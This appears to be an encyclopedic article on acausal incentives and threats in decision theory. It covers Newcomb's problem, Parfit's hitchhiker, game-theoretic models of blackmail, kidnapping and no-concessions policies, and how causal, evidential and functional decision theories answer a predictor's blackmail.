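# Incentives that work through prediction: threats, commitment and the hostage analogy in decision theory

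## How a prediction can act as an incentive

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Most of it deals with acts chosen for their effects, such as taking an umbrella to keep off the rain. A smaller and more disputed part deals with agents whose choices other people predict. If others reward or harm an agent according to what they predict it will do, the agent may have a reason to do what they would reward, even though its act comes too late to cause their prediction.

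Suppose a government declines to pay a ransom for a citizen whom kidnappers already hold. The hostage may die as a result. The officials accept that risk because they expect other would-be kidnappers to hear of the refusal and conclude that seizing this country's citizens brings no money. This is ordinary cause and effect with a delay, and records of kidnappings could in principle show whether refusing works.

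Suppose that a threatener studies one particular target, forecasts how that target would answer a demand, and only then decides to send it. Nobody else will learn what the target does, and the two will have no further dealings, so refusing would not discourage future threats. It also cannot change the forecast, which has already been made. The target may still reason that threateners like this one leave people alone when they foresee a refusal, so it is better to be someone who refuses. This is an *acausal incentive*, a reason to act that comes from how others' predictions depend on what one would do, rather than from anything the act causes. The threatener here is a *predictor*, an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast before the other chooses. Philosophers disagree about whether acausal incentives are reasons at all, and most of their debate has been about a puzzle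 involving boxes of money.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw one-boxing, or left the box empty if she foresaw two-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has left before the agent chooses.

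| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news, in expectation, about how things stand. An agent who follows it treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99; if she takes both, with probability 0.01. So she works out:

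- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The contents of the box are not an effect of the choice, so an agent who follows CDT gives the box some probability *p* of being full and uses the same *p* for both options:

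- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. If she knows herself well enough to foresee that she will take both, she should set *p* at about 1%, and her figures become $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Followers of both theories value two-boxing at $11,000. They disagree only about whether one-boxing would bring $990,000 or $10,000, which depends on what "would" should mean.

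The case for taking both boxes can also be made without probabilities. It relies on a principle philosophers call dominance, which Yudkowsky (2010) states in *Timeless Decision Theory*: if an agent prefers one act to another both given that some fact holds and given that it doesn't, and her choice cannot causally affect that fact, she should prefer that act. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. A friend who could see inside the box would want her to take both in either case.

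One objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, as a strange benefactor might pay people to believe that the sky is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that a causal theorist can concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in advance, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. This concession will matter for threats. Yudkowsky and Soares think the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question, because their predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how the agent reasons, and anyone can get the million by being predictably a one-boxer. Philosophers are divided, with 39% choosing two boxes and 31% choosing one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

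### What depends on a choice

One-boxing looks suspiciously like trying to change the facts by changing the evidence for them, and in other cases that is plainly a mistake. Yudkowsky gives an example about chewing gum. Of people who chew gum, 90% die of throat abscesses before the age of 50; of people who do not, 10% do. But the cause is a gene, which gives people both abscesses and a taste for gum, and the gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die and 99% of abstainers. Among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone does better to chew. Yet it would be bad news to learn that one had chewed, and so an agent who follows EDT in its simple form abstains. (Some defenders of EDT deny this, with an argument that would generally make them two-boxers as well.)

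Yudkowsky argues against treating one-boxing and abstaining from gum as the same error, because the two cases differ even for someone who cares only about causes. He asks what a follower of CDT would commit to beforehand. If she could irrevocably commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, she would, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in. She would have no reason to commit to giving up gum, because no commitment can change her genes.

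Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor's model of the agent. They compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but they show the same answer because they compute the same thing. A gene does not compute the agent's decision. This distinction leads to a third approach, the *policy-based theories*, which evaluate the agent's whole decision rule, including its effect on predictions. The main ones are timeless decision theory (TDT), from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper; updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and in which the agent follows the plan that looked best before she learned which situation she was in; and functional decision theory (FDT), in which she asks what would follow from each possible output of her decision procedure. An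 agent who follows any of these theories takes one box and chews the gum.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, contrasts the theories by what an agent changes about the real world when she imagines doing an act in order to weigh it. Under CDT, she changes only the act and whatever it causes. Under EDT, she changes everything that correlates with the act, including her own genes. Under FDT, which lies between the two, she changes the act, its effects, and any forecast that rests on a model of her decision procedure.

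Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of the middle position is that it requires reasoning from logically impossible premises. A fixed procedure given a fixed problem can have only one output, so asking what would happen if the output were different is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 7,000. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be contradictory. A causal theorist can fairly reply that until someone supplies the account, FDT offers verdicts without a general rule for reaching them.

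### Parfit's hitchhiker

Another thought experiment is closer to the situation of people who make and receive threats. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He has no money on him, so he promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward to be paid when he gets home. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The stranger sees that the promise is empty and drives off, so Parfit spends the night in the desert, when he would have done better by being trustworthy.

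Parfit thinks the man in the desert cannot simply decide to keep his word. A man who knows that he never acts against his own interest knows that he will not pay, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. He first has to become a different sort of person. Parfit concludes that it is rational in self-interested terms for such a man to change his disposition if he can, though the later payment remains irrational in those terms. This resembles the causal theorist's concession about the boxes.

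Later writers put the traveller in greater danger and used the case to test decision theories. In the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst and the driver is perfectly selfish and an expert at reading faces. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, treat death as equivalent to losing $1,000,000, and have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, a follower of CDT doesn't pay, because she has nothing to gain by it. More surprisingly, a follower of EDT doesn't pay either. She already knows that she is safe, so paying would give her no new evidence about the rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them behind.

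If the driver is equally likely to misjudge an honest promise and a false one, a traveller who would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. One who would not pay dies 99 times in 100, for an expected loss of $990,000. A follower of FDT therefore pays, even when she is standing safely in front of the cash machine. According to the Alignment Forum, she reasons that she answered the driver in the desert by consulting a model of what she would do in town. The same procedure produces both the model and the later act, so if it ends in keeping the money, it also led to an answer that the driver did not believe.

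### Threats and offers

The driver makes an *offer*: a conditional plan to benefit someone who agrees, compared with what would have happened without it. A *threat* is a conditional plan to harm someone who does not comply, made in order to gain compliance. (What would have happened without the plan is sometimes hard to say, and some of the later disputes turn on it.)

The hitchhiker's case is the friendly counterpart of a threat because the order of events is the same. Someone forecasts what an agent will do, acts on the forecast, and leaves the agent with a choice that involves a loss but can no longer change that action. The cases differ in which disposition attracts good treatment. The driver rescues a traveller if he expects to be paid, but the same expectation leads a threatener who can predict to send a demand. So the reasoning that makes the traveller pay seems to make the target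 refuse, and this is the basis of the claim that a rational agent would refuse a predictor's blackmail.

The threatener faces a problem like the hitchhiker's. Once the target has refused, *following through* (carrying out the threat) usually harms the threatener and no longer gains him anything. A threat is *credible* when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out, and a selfish threatener who can reconsider after a refusal may find it hard to give the target that reason. One remedy is a *commitment*, which is anything that fixes a later choice in advance so that others can rely on it. Targets can use commitments too. A government with a *no-concessions policy*, a standing rule of granting hostage-takers nothing they demand, hopes kidnappers will treat the rule as a commitment.

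### Reputation, commitment and prediction

There are three ways an agent's firmness can affect how others treat it. They are easy to confuse, and the comparison between hostage policy and Newcomb's problem depends on distinguishing them.

Reputation depends on what happens after the act. The government refuses, kidnappers hear of it, and the next group expects a refusal. This reason to refuse disappears if nobody hears of the refusal or there is no next group.

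Visible commitment also works forward in time, because the other side sees the agent's earlier act and responds to it. Parfit borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber breaks into a remote house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. Parfit thinks the owner would almost certainly do best to make himself very irrational immediately, since threats have little influence on a man who has visibly stopped responding to reasons. The irrevocable resolution to take one box is another example. A follower of CDT can approve of both commitments, because in each case the agent's act causes the other side to behave differently.

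A threatener who understands how the target makes decisions can predict its response without an audience or an earlier binding commitment. This is the only kind of prediction that can make an incentive acausal, since the forecast already exists when the target chooses and the choice has no effect on it.

In practice the channels mix. Kidnappers who expect a government to refuse probably do so because it refused last year. That earlier refusal helped cause this year's forecast, but this year's refusal did not. One way to separate the channels is to imagine a target that has made no commitments and whose choice is secret and final. Reputation and commitment then give it no reason to refuse. If it still has a reason, beyond what it would lose by yielding and any principle against yielding, that reason is acausal. A no-concessions policy could therefore succeed entirely through reputation without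 helping to settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

### Forecasts that are only fairly good

The argument works with a predictor much less accurate than 99%. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy. An agent who counts the forecast as depending on her choice values one box at *q* × $1,000,000 and both boxes at (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one box is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 0.5005. Accuracy barely better than chance is enough because the prize is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000. With a prize of $2,000, the accuracy would have to exceed 75%. Yudkowsky and Soares use their calculators to make the same point, that errors weaken the connection between forecast and choice but don't remove it. Either calculator might have a fault, but someone who sees 7336 on one can still be fairly sure of what the other shows.

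People make forecasts of that quality in ordinary life. Employers judge candidates in interviews, lenders decide whom to trust, and householders decide whether to let a stranger in out of the rain. People reveal information about what they are going to do through their faces and voices, and they have poor control over this. Parfit thought that most people, for most of their lives, would probably be worse off if they were disposed never to act against their own interest than if they had some other disposition.

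Being readable creates an acausal incentive only if the prediction depends on what the person would decide. Suppose the driver in the desert judges travellers by whether they have a cold manner, and most cold people do not pay. A traveller who has been cold since childhood gets left behind even if he would have paid. Across the population, a cold manner is correlated with not paying, as chewing gum is with abscesses, but the driver's prediction does not depend on what this particular traveller would do. The case changes if the traveller knows he means to cheat and that knowledge shows on his face, because he would have looked different if he had decided differently. How much everyday character-reading works in this second way is a question for psychology, since the thought experiments stipulate the answer.

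## What makes a threat credible: models of kidnapping and commitment

A kidnapper who kills his hostage can no longer collect a ransom, and he faces a heavier punishment if the police catch him. If the family refuses to pay, he would usually do better to let the hostage go, and the family may well know it. Most threats have this weakness, yet people do give in to them. In the 1950s, economists began to build models to explain why.

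### How likely the harm has to be

Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, gave a public lecture on the problem in Boston in March 1959. The RAND Corporation, the research institute he joined that summer, reprinted it as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells its opening example, which came from a newspaper. In December 1958 a "little old lady" pushed a note through a bank teller's window in New York. The note said that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with money. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and about ninety customers behind her, and he handed over $3,420. (She dropped the bag on the pavement outside, and ran away when somebody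 tried to give it back to her.)

In Ellsberg's model the target can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish. Casselman assigns the teller a loss of 0 for successful resistance and 100 for the acid.

| | She accepts | She punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Teller resists | loses 0 | loses 100 |
| Teller complies | loses 20 | does not arise, since she leaves with the money |

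Let *p* be the teller's probability that she would throw the acid if he refused. He loses 100 × *p* on average if he resists and 20 for certain if he complies, so he does better to comply whenever *p* is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. In general, it is the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment, both measured from the outcome in which the target resists and is not punished.

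So a threat can work even on a target who thinks it is probably a bluff. A teller who is 75% sure that nothing will happen to him should still hand over the money. The threatener can also compensate for low credibility by asking for less. If the teller lost only 10 by complying, the critical risk would fall to 1/10.

Her own costs do not appear in the table, but they matter because the teller will think about them when he estimates *p*. Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can raise that estimate. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down, or leave the target unsure of what it would be rational for the threatener to do. He can also appear irrational, or really be irrational, which was how Ellsberg saw Hitler. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art, because the payoffs and risks are all subjective estimates. Casselman also doubts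 that anyone could measure them well enough in real life to compute a critical risk.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling, from whom Parfit borrowed the robber and the safe, worked on the same questions at about the same time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he starts with warnings that need no special support. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if his rival does may only be describing what would be in his interest anyway. A threat is harder to make credible when the threatener would have no incentive to carry it out, either before the target's choice or after it. He gains from the target's belief that he will do the harm, but nothing from the harm itself. He therefore wants to be bound to carry out the threat, because being more certain to follow through makes him less likely to have to.

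Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," and illustrates this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. If the buyer merely says that $16,000 is his final offer, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying the house for $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he will not pay it.

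The seller has to know about the bet, and it has to be hard to undo. Otherwise the seller might look for the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer. A threatener can also stake his reputation on following through, or hire an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, but these devices have similar weaknesses. Schelling remarks that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way of committing themselves. If a threat fails, both sides would prefer that it not be carried out, so any loophole the target can see makes the threat less credible beforehand. He suggests that a threatener whose threat to kill by violence would not be believed might cut off the food supply instead. That starts with a small act that does him little harm, and it leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent death by starvation.

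Targets can use the same tactics. They can do what a threat would forbid before anyone makes the threat, share the risk with others, or make themselves impossible to reach. Schelling observes that a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot communicate with the victim's friends or relatives, and he suggests a "perhaps impractical" law to confine all those friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs. Timing is essential to these defences. A target must show obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, because showing it afterwards only ensures that both sides suffer. Schelling thinks genuine obstinacy may be the best defence, since it is more convincing than pretending, but it too fails if the threatener does not notice it.

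Promises need commitment as well. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once he is home nothing would hold him to it. He can confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has done nothing of the kind, he might do it in the kidnapper's presence, so that each could expose the other.

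The prisoner is in the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a captor in place of the driver. His freedom depends on the captor predicting that he will later do something he will then have no selfish reason to do. Schelling's remedy is to change the prisoner's later incentives. A follower of FDT would say that the prisoner needs no guilty secret if the captor can predict him as well as the driver predicts the hitchhiker, because the link between his later conduct and the captor's prediction already gives him a reason to keep quiet.

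### When a threat is worth making

The critical risk describes the target's decision. The threatener has a decision of his own, which depends on how likely the target is to pay. Let *D* be the ransom, *c* the cost of making the threat, *k* the further cost of following through, and *r* the probability that the target pays. If the threatener always follows through after a refusal, a threat brings him on average

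*r* × *D* − (1 − *r*) × *k* − *c*

This is better than doing nothing if it is above zero, which means that

*r* > (*k* + *c*) / (*D* + *k*)

If the ransom is $1,000, following through costs $500 and threatening costs $100, the threshold probability of payment is (500 + 100)/(1,000 + 500), or 40%. A threatener who thinks the target is less likely than that to pay should not make the threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* uses the same order of moves: the threatener decides whether to threaten, the target decides whether to give in, and the threatener then decides whether to follow through. The essay looks for changes to each factor that would make extortion less attractive. In the example, either raising the cost of threatening from $100 to $400 or halving the ransom raises the threshold to 0.6. A threatener who enjoys following through is much harder to deter. If he would gain $200 from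 the harm itself, *k* is −$200, and he comes out $100 ahead even when he is sure the target will refuse.

A bluffer, who never means to follow through, needs *r* to exceed only *c*/*D*, or 0.1, but a target who knows that he is bluffing will not pay. One solution is for the threatener to pay the $500 in advance, so that he has nothing more to lose by following through. Eric Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that sinking costs early can help to make nuisance suits, which are meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement, a credible threat. But the threatener now loses the $500 even when the target pays, so he needs a more compliant target, and his threshold rises from 0.4 to 600/1,000, or 0.6.

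A threatener who can predict has a different advantage. He can estimate *r* separately for each target. Suppose that half of all targets would pay. Without a forecast, *r* is 0.5 for everyone, so he threatens them all, including those who will refuse. If his forecasts are right 80% of the time for both payers and refusers, only 20% of the people he expects to refuse would pay. That is below the threshold of 0.4, so he leaves them alone. If his forecasts were right only 55% of the time, 45% of the expected refusers would pay, and he would still threaten them. In this example, a disposition to refuse protects a target only when the forecasts are more than 60% accurate, which is higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

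The calculation assumes that the threatener incurs *k* after a refusal. Whether he would have any reason to do so at that point is a separate dispute.

### A kidnapper with a temper

The game theorist Reinhard Selten combined both sides' decisions in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends his work. The players are a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and the model treats the police as an element of chance.

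1. The kidnapper decides whether to seize the hostage. If he does not, nobody gains or loses anything.
2. If he does, he names a ransom.
3. The family offers some amount between nothing and the full demand.
4. The kidnapper may lose his temper at a low offer and kill the hostage. The probability is *a* × (1 − offer/demand), where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. A full offer carries no risk, and an offer of nothing carries the risk *a*.
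5. If he keeps his temper, he chooses between releasing the hostage for the sum on offer and killing the hostage anyway.
6. The police catch him with probability *g*. If he released the hostage, they return the ransom to the family and he suffers a loss *X*. If he killed the hostage, he suffers at least as great a loss when they catch him, and some loss even when they do not. The hostage's death costs the family *W*.

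Selten looked for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a set of plans, one for each player, such that neither would want to depart from their own at any point the game could reach. This rules out threats that the threatener would not carry out when the time came. One finds the equilibrium by starting from the last choice and working back.

The kidnapper's last choice is whether to kill the hostage in cold blood. He never does, because releasing the hostage brings him money if he escapes, and if he is caught he loses no more than he would by killing. If killing in cold blood were the only danger, the family would offer nothing and nobody would kidnap. The family has reason to fear only because the kidnapper might lose his temper and kill the hostage.

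Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.5, the hostage's death would cost the family the equivalent of $1,200,000, the police catch one kidnapper in five, and capture costs the kidnapper $1,000,000. If the family offers nothing, it has a half chance of losing $1,200,000, an expected loss of $600,000. If it meets a demand for $500,000, its expected loss is only $400,000, since it has a one-in-five chance of getting the money back. In Selten's solution the family pays in full any demand up to

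*a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *g*)

which here comes to $500,000. Greed beyond that point does the kidnapper no good. If he asks for $1,000,000, the family's best reply is to offer $250,000 and accept a 37.5% risk that he kills the hostage. If he asks for $1,500,000 or more, it offers nothing. So he asks for $500,000, gets it, and releases the hostage. His expected gain is $200,000 after allowing for the chance of capture.

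If the police catch 30% of kidnappers instead of 20%, the family will pay more because it is more likely to get its money back. The ransom rises to about $571,000, but the kidnapper's expected gain falls to $100,000. Once the police catch more than 40%, he no longer expects to gain from kidnapping, so he doesn't attempt it.

Selten's kidnapper also profits from his temper, though he never loses it because the family pays in full. If *a* were 0.8, he could demand about $667,000. Kidnappers therefore have a motive to use Ellsberg's fourth technique, seeming more violent than they are. The model leaves out such pretence because it assumes the family knows *a*, whereas a real family would have to guess it from how the kidnapper sounds on the telephone.

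Iqbal and colleagues drop the assumption that the police are equally likely to catch a kidnapper whether he releases the hostage or kills him. If killing makes capture more likely, releasing the hostage is still the best choice. If release makes capture more likely, killing him deliberately can become rational. Release might have this effect because a freed hostage, like Schelling's prisoner, can describe his captor to the police. A family facing such a kidnapper could pay the full ransom and still lose the hostage, so it has less reason to pay.

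The family in Selten's game would be safer if it could commit in advance to offering nothing. The kidnapper would then expect no ransom and some risk of prison, so he would leave the family alone. But once he has the hostage, paying costs the family $200,000 less in expectation than refusing, and the game includes no earlier move that would commit the family to refusing.

### A pledge never to pay

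Governments try to make that move. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), the economists Lapan and Sandler ask when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In *Terrorism & game theory* (2003), Sandler and Arce describe the usual reasoning, that hostage-takers with nothing to gain will stop taking hostages, and explain how the model shows it to be incomplete.

The government moves first and decides how much to spend on protection. More protection makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then estimate how likely they are to seize hostages, and how likely the government is to concede if they do. They attack if their expected payoff is positive. The game has four possible endings: no attack, a failed attempt, a seizure that wins concessions, and a seizure that wins none.

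The pledge can deter terrorists even if it is not perfectly credible. Suppose that a seizure is worth 10 to them if the government concedes and −2 if it refuses, that a failed attempt is worth −4, and that half of all attempts succeed. If the terrorists are certain that the government will refuse, an attack is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−4) = −3, so they stay away. They attack only if they think the government is more than 50% likely to concede. A government that they expect to concede one time in ten would therefore still deter them.

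Several things can undo this result. The first is that some terrorists gain from a seizure even when the government refuses, because it publicizes their cause. If that publicity makes a seizure without concessions worth 5 instead of −2, an attack on a government that will certainly refuse is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4), or 0.5. The pledge then no longer deters an attack. More protection might, since the value would fall to −0.4 if only 40% of attempts succeeded. But even protection would not deter a group that counts a failed attempt as martyrdom, and so as a gain.

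The government may also break its word. When it makes the pledge, it does not know who the hostages will be or how bad the consequences of refusing will be. If terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing is worse for the government than conceding, and it will regret its pledge. Economists call such a policy *time-inconsistent* because it is the best plan in advance, but the planner will want to abandon it later. Terrorists who understand this and can choose their victims have reason to seize the people for whom the government would make an exception. They could then learn little from the government's average record of firmness about how it would treat the hostage they have in mind.

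Sandler and Arce give two cases of governments that had firmly advocated never negotiating with hostage takers but were later willing to make concessions. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in May 1974. The cases prove that such governments sometimes make concessions, but finding out how many kidnappings their pledges had prevented requires records of real kidnappings.

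According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works in the model under four conditions. Terrorists must believe it. Both sides must have all the relevant information, including how much a refusal will hurt the government. The terrorists must have nothing to gain except concessions. And the government must spend enough on protection to prevent successful seizures. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice, and in a later survey, *Terrorism* (2007), they count at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold. As a remedy, they discuss commitment in Schelling's sense, through a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment that would stop officials from giving in. Lapan and Sandler also look at a version with several periods, in which a government that concedes today later suffers from a loss of reputation.

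A government that did manage to bind itself to a no-concessions policy might also regret it because the policy can rule out things the government would have wanted to do if nobody had threatened it. In *Pirates and Negotiations*, the law professor Michael Dorf imagines that giving up Kashmir would serve India's long-term interest and remove many terrorists' motive for attacking it. India might still hold on to Kashmir to avoid rewarding terrorism. Dorf suspects that this would be a mistake if no further demands were to follow. He thinks holding out could be rational for Israel in the West Bank and Gaza, where giving up land under fire might encourage further attacks.

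These models show what follows from their assumptions, not how kidnappers actually behave. The $500,000 ransom in Selten's game depends on a formula for the kidnapper's temper, and only evidence about real kidnappers could show whether that formula is accurate. Schelling acknowledged that results that assume rational, calculating players may be a good approximation of actual behaviour or a caricature of it. Ellsberg became more doubtful with experience. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, his 1970 notes on the failure of American threats in Vietnam, he wrote that the models left out complications so important that their relevance to other real crises was "both limited and suspect."

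### From captors to predictors

Even in theory, the hostage models apply only partly to a predictor. The table compares the hostage case, where a government has announced a no-concessions policy, with the predictor case, where the target has announced nothing and nobody else will learn its answer. It marks which elements can still influence events through ordinary cause and effect in the predictor case.

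| Hostage case | Counterpart in the predictor case | Causal channel in the predictor case |
|---|---|---|
| **Captor**, who judges from past ransoms and public statements whether seizing someone will pay | Threatener, who judges from a model of how the target makes decisions | Lost: the target's choice comes after the forecast and cannot alter it |
| **Hostage**, who may die if the government refuses | Whatever the target loses if the threatener follows through | Kept: refusing can bring the harm about |
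| **Ransom** | Whatever the target hands over | Kept: yielding causes the loss |
| **Announced policy**, which captors hear of before they act | The target's unannounced disposition to refuse | Lost: the target has made no earlier announcement for the threatener to respond to |
| **Later victims**, whom captors leave alone after hearing of a refusal | Nobody, since there is no audience and no next threat | Lost |

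The two rows that keep their causal channel are the two losses in Ellsberg's matrix. A follower of CDT who has received the predictor's threat can therefore decide as the bank teller did, by comparing the chance of punishment with the critical risk. The announced policy and the later victims could justify a government in refusing even when the chance of punishment exceeds the critical risk, but neither counts in this decision.

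A government's refusal comes too late to prevent the kidnapping that has already happened, just as the refusal of a predictor's target comes too late to change the forecast. But the government can hope that refusing will protect other people from being kidnapped. The predictor's target has nobody else to protect, so any reason it has to refuse above the critical risk, apart from a principle against yielding, would have to be acausal.

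## The argument for refusing a predictor's threats

The bank teller in Ellsberg's example had to guess whether the woman would carry out her threat to throw the acid. In decision theorists' cases involving predictors, the target knows that refusing will bring the harm. She also knows that the threatener would have left her alone if he had foreseen a refusal.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a case they call *counterfactual blackmail*. An AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also developed a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent has paid $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, so he will release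 the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

If the virus is already out, an agent that follows CDT pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it against an agent that would refuse to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar, smaller-scale case called *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He cannot stop the program once it is running. He predicts the target's behavior perfectly, and since he does not want to incriminate himself, he starts the program only if he foresees that she will pay. He then informs her by letter that it has started.

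The program is a commitment of the kind Schelling recommended. It leaves the blackmailer no choice after a refusal, so nobody needs to ask whether he would follow through. By Ellsberg's test the target should pay, because the chance of punishment if she refuses is 100%, far above her critical risk of $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%.

### Three ways of reading the letter

A follower of CDT takes it as settled that the program is running. She can lose $1,000 or $1,000,000, so she pays.

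A follower of EDT also pays, although she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. She cannot see into the opaque box in that problem, so her choice is evidence of what the predictor did. When she receives a threat, she already knows what he did because she has his letter, so refusing would only be evidence that she is about to lose $1,000,000. For the same reason, she keeps her money in the hitchhiker's case once she is safe in town.

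A follower of FDT asks what would follow from each answer that her decision procedure could give to such a letter. The blackmailer worked out that answer before he decided whether to start the program, so his decision varies with it:

- If the procedure ends in paying, he foresees this and starts the program. She loses $1,000.
- If it ends in refusing, he foresees this and leaves her alone. She loses nothing.

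So she refuses. A blackmailer who can follow her reasoning gains nothing by writing to her, and he targets agents who use CDT or EDT instead.

This reasoning is odd for someone already holding the letter, since she refuses to pay on the grounds that people who refuse do not get letters. If the blackmailer is infallible, she will never be in that position, so she loses nothing by planning to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent is in a sense acting as if it cannot tell whether it is really facing the threat or is only the threatener's prediction of the agent. The predicted agent faces the same choice, and its refusal does prevent the threat. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a related policy-based theory and argues that setting aside what one has observed becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others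 reliable assurances.

### Commitments that come too late

Followers of CDT and EDT can see that they would do better as refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both kinds of agent would pay to bind themselves in advance. If they could always do so in time, it would hardly matter in practice which theory a target followed.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, *retro blackmail*, in which a commitment to refuse comes too late for a follower of CDT. The researcher copies the agent's original code. Afterwards, but before he decides about the virus, the agent gets an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher knows about this opportunity and uses the old copy to predict whether the agent will take it.

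An agent that follows CDT does not rewrite itself, because doing so now would not affect the copy or, therefore, the researcher's decision. If the virus comes anyway, the agent would rather be free to pay $100 million than be bound to lose $150 million. If it is certain that the copy will also decline to rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. An agent that follows UDT reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it rewrites itself and the researcher leaves it alone.

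The case separates two ideas that UDT combines. The first is to choose a whole policy before observing anything, instead of choosing an act afterwards. The second is to count logical as well as causal connections between an agent and a model of it. An agent that adopted only the first idea would refuse in counterfactual blackmail but still pay in retro blackmail. So the argument for refusing a predictor whose information predates any commitment depends on the second idea, which still lacks a satisfactory general account.

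An agent can also become a refuser without changing decision theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man named Donald whose blackmailer, Stormy, would suffer along with him if his secret came out. If Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than give in, refusing is the best choice by CDT's standard, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz says that to build an agent for a world like ours, he would give a follower of CDT the right feelings, including some concern for others. This weakens one argument for FDT. Threateners avoid people who will refuse, which is a reason to be such a person, but it doesn't favour any particular explanation of why refusing is rational.

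### How accurate the forecasts must be

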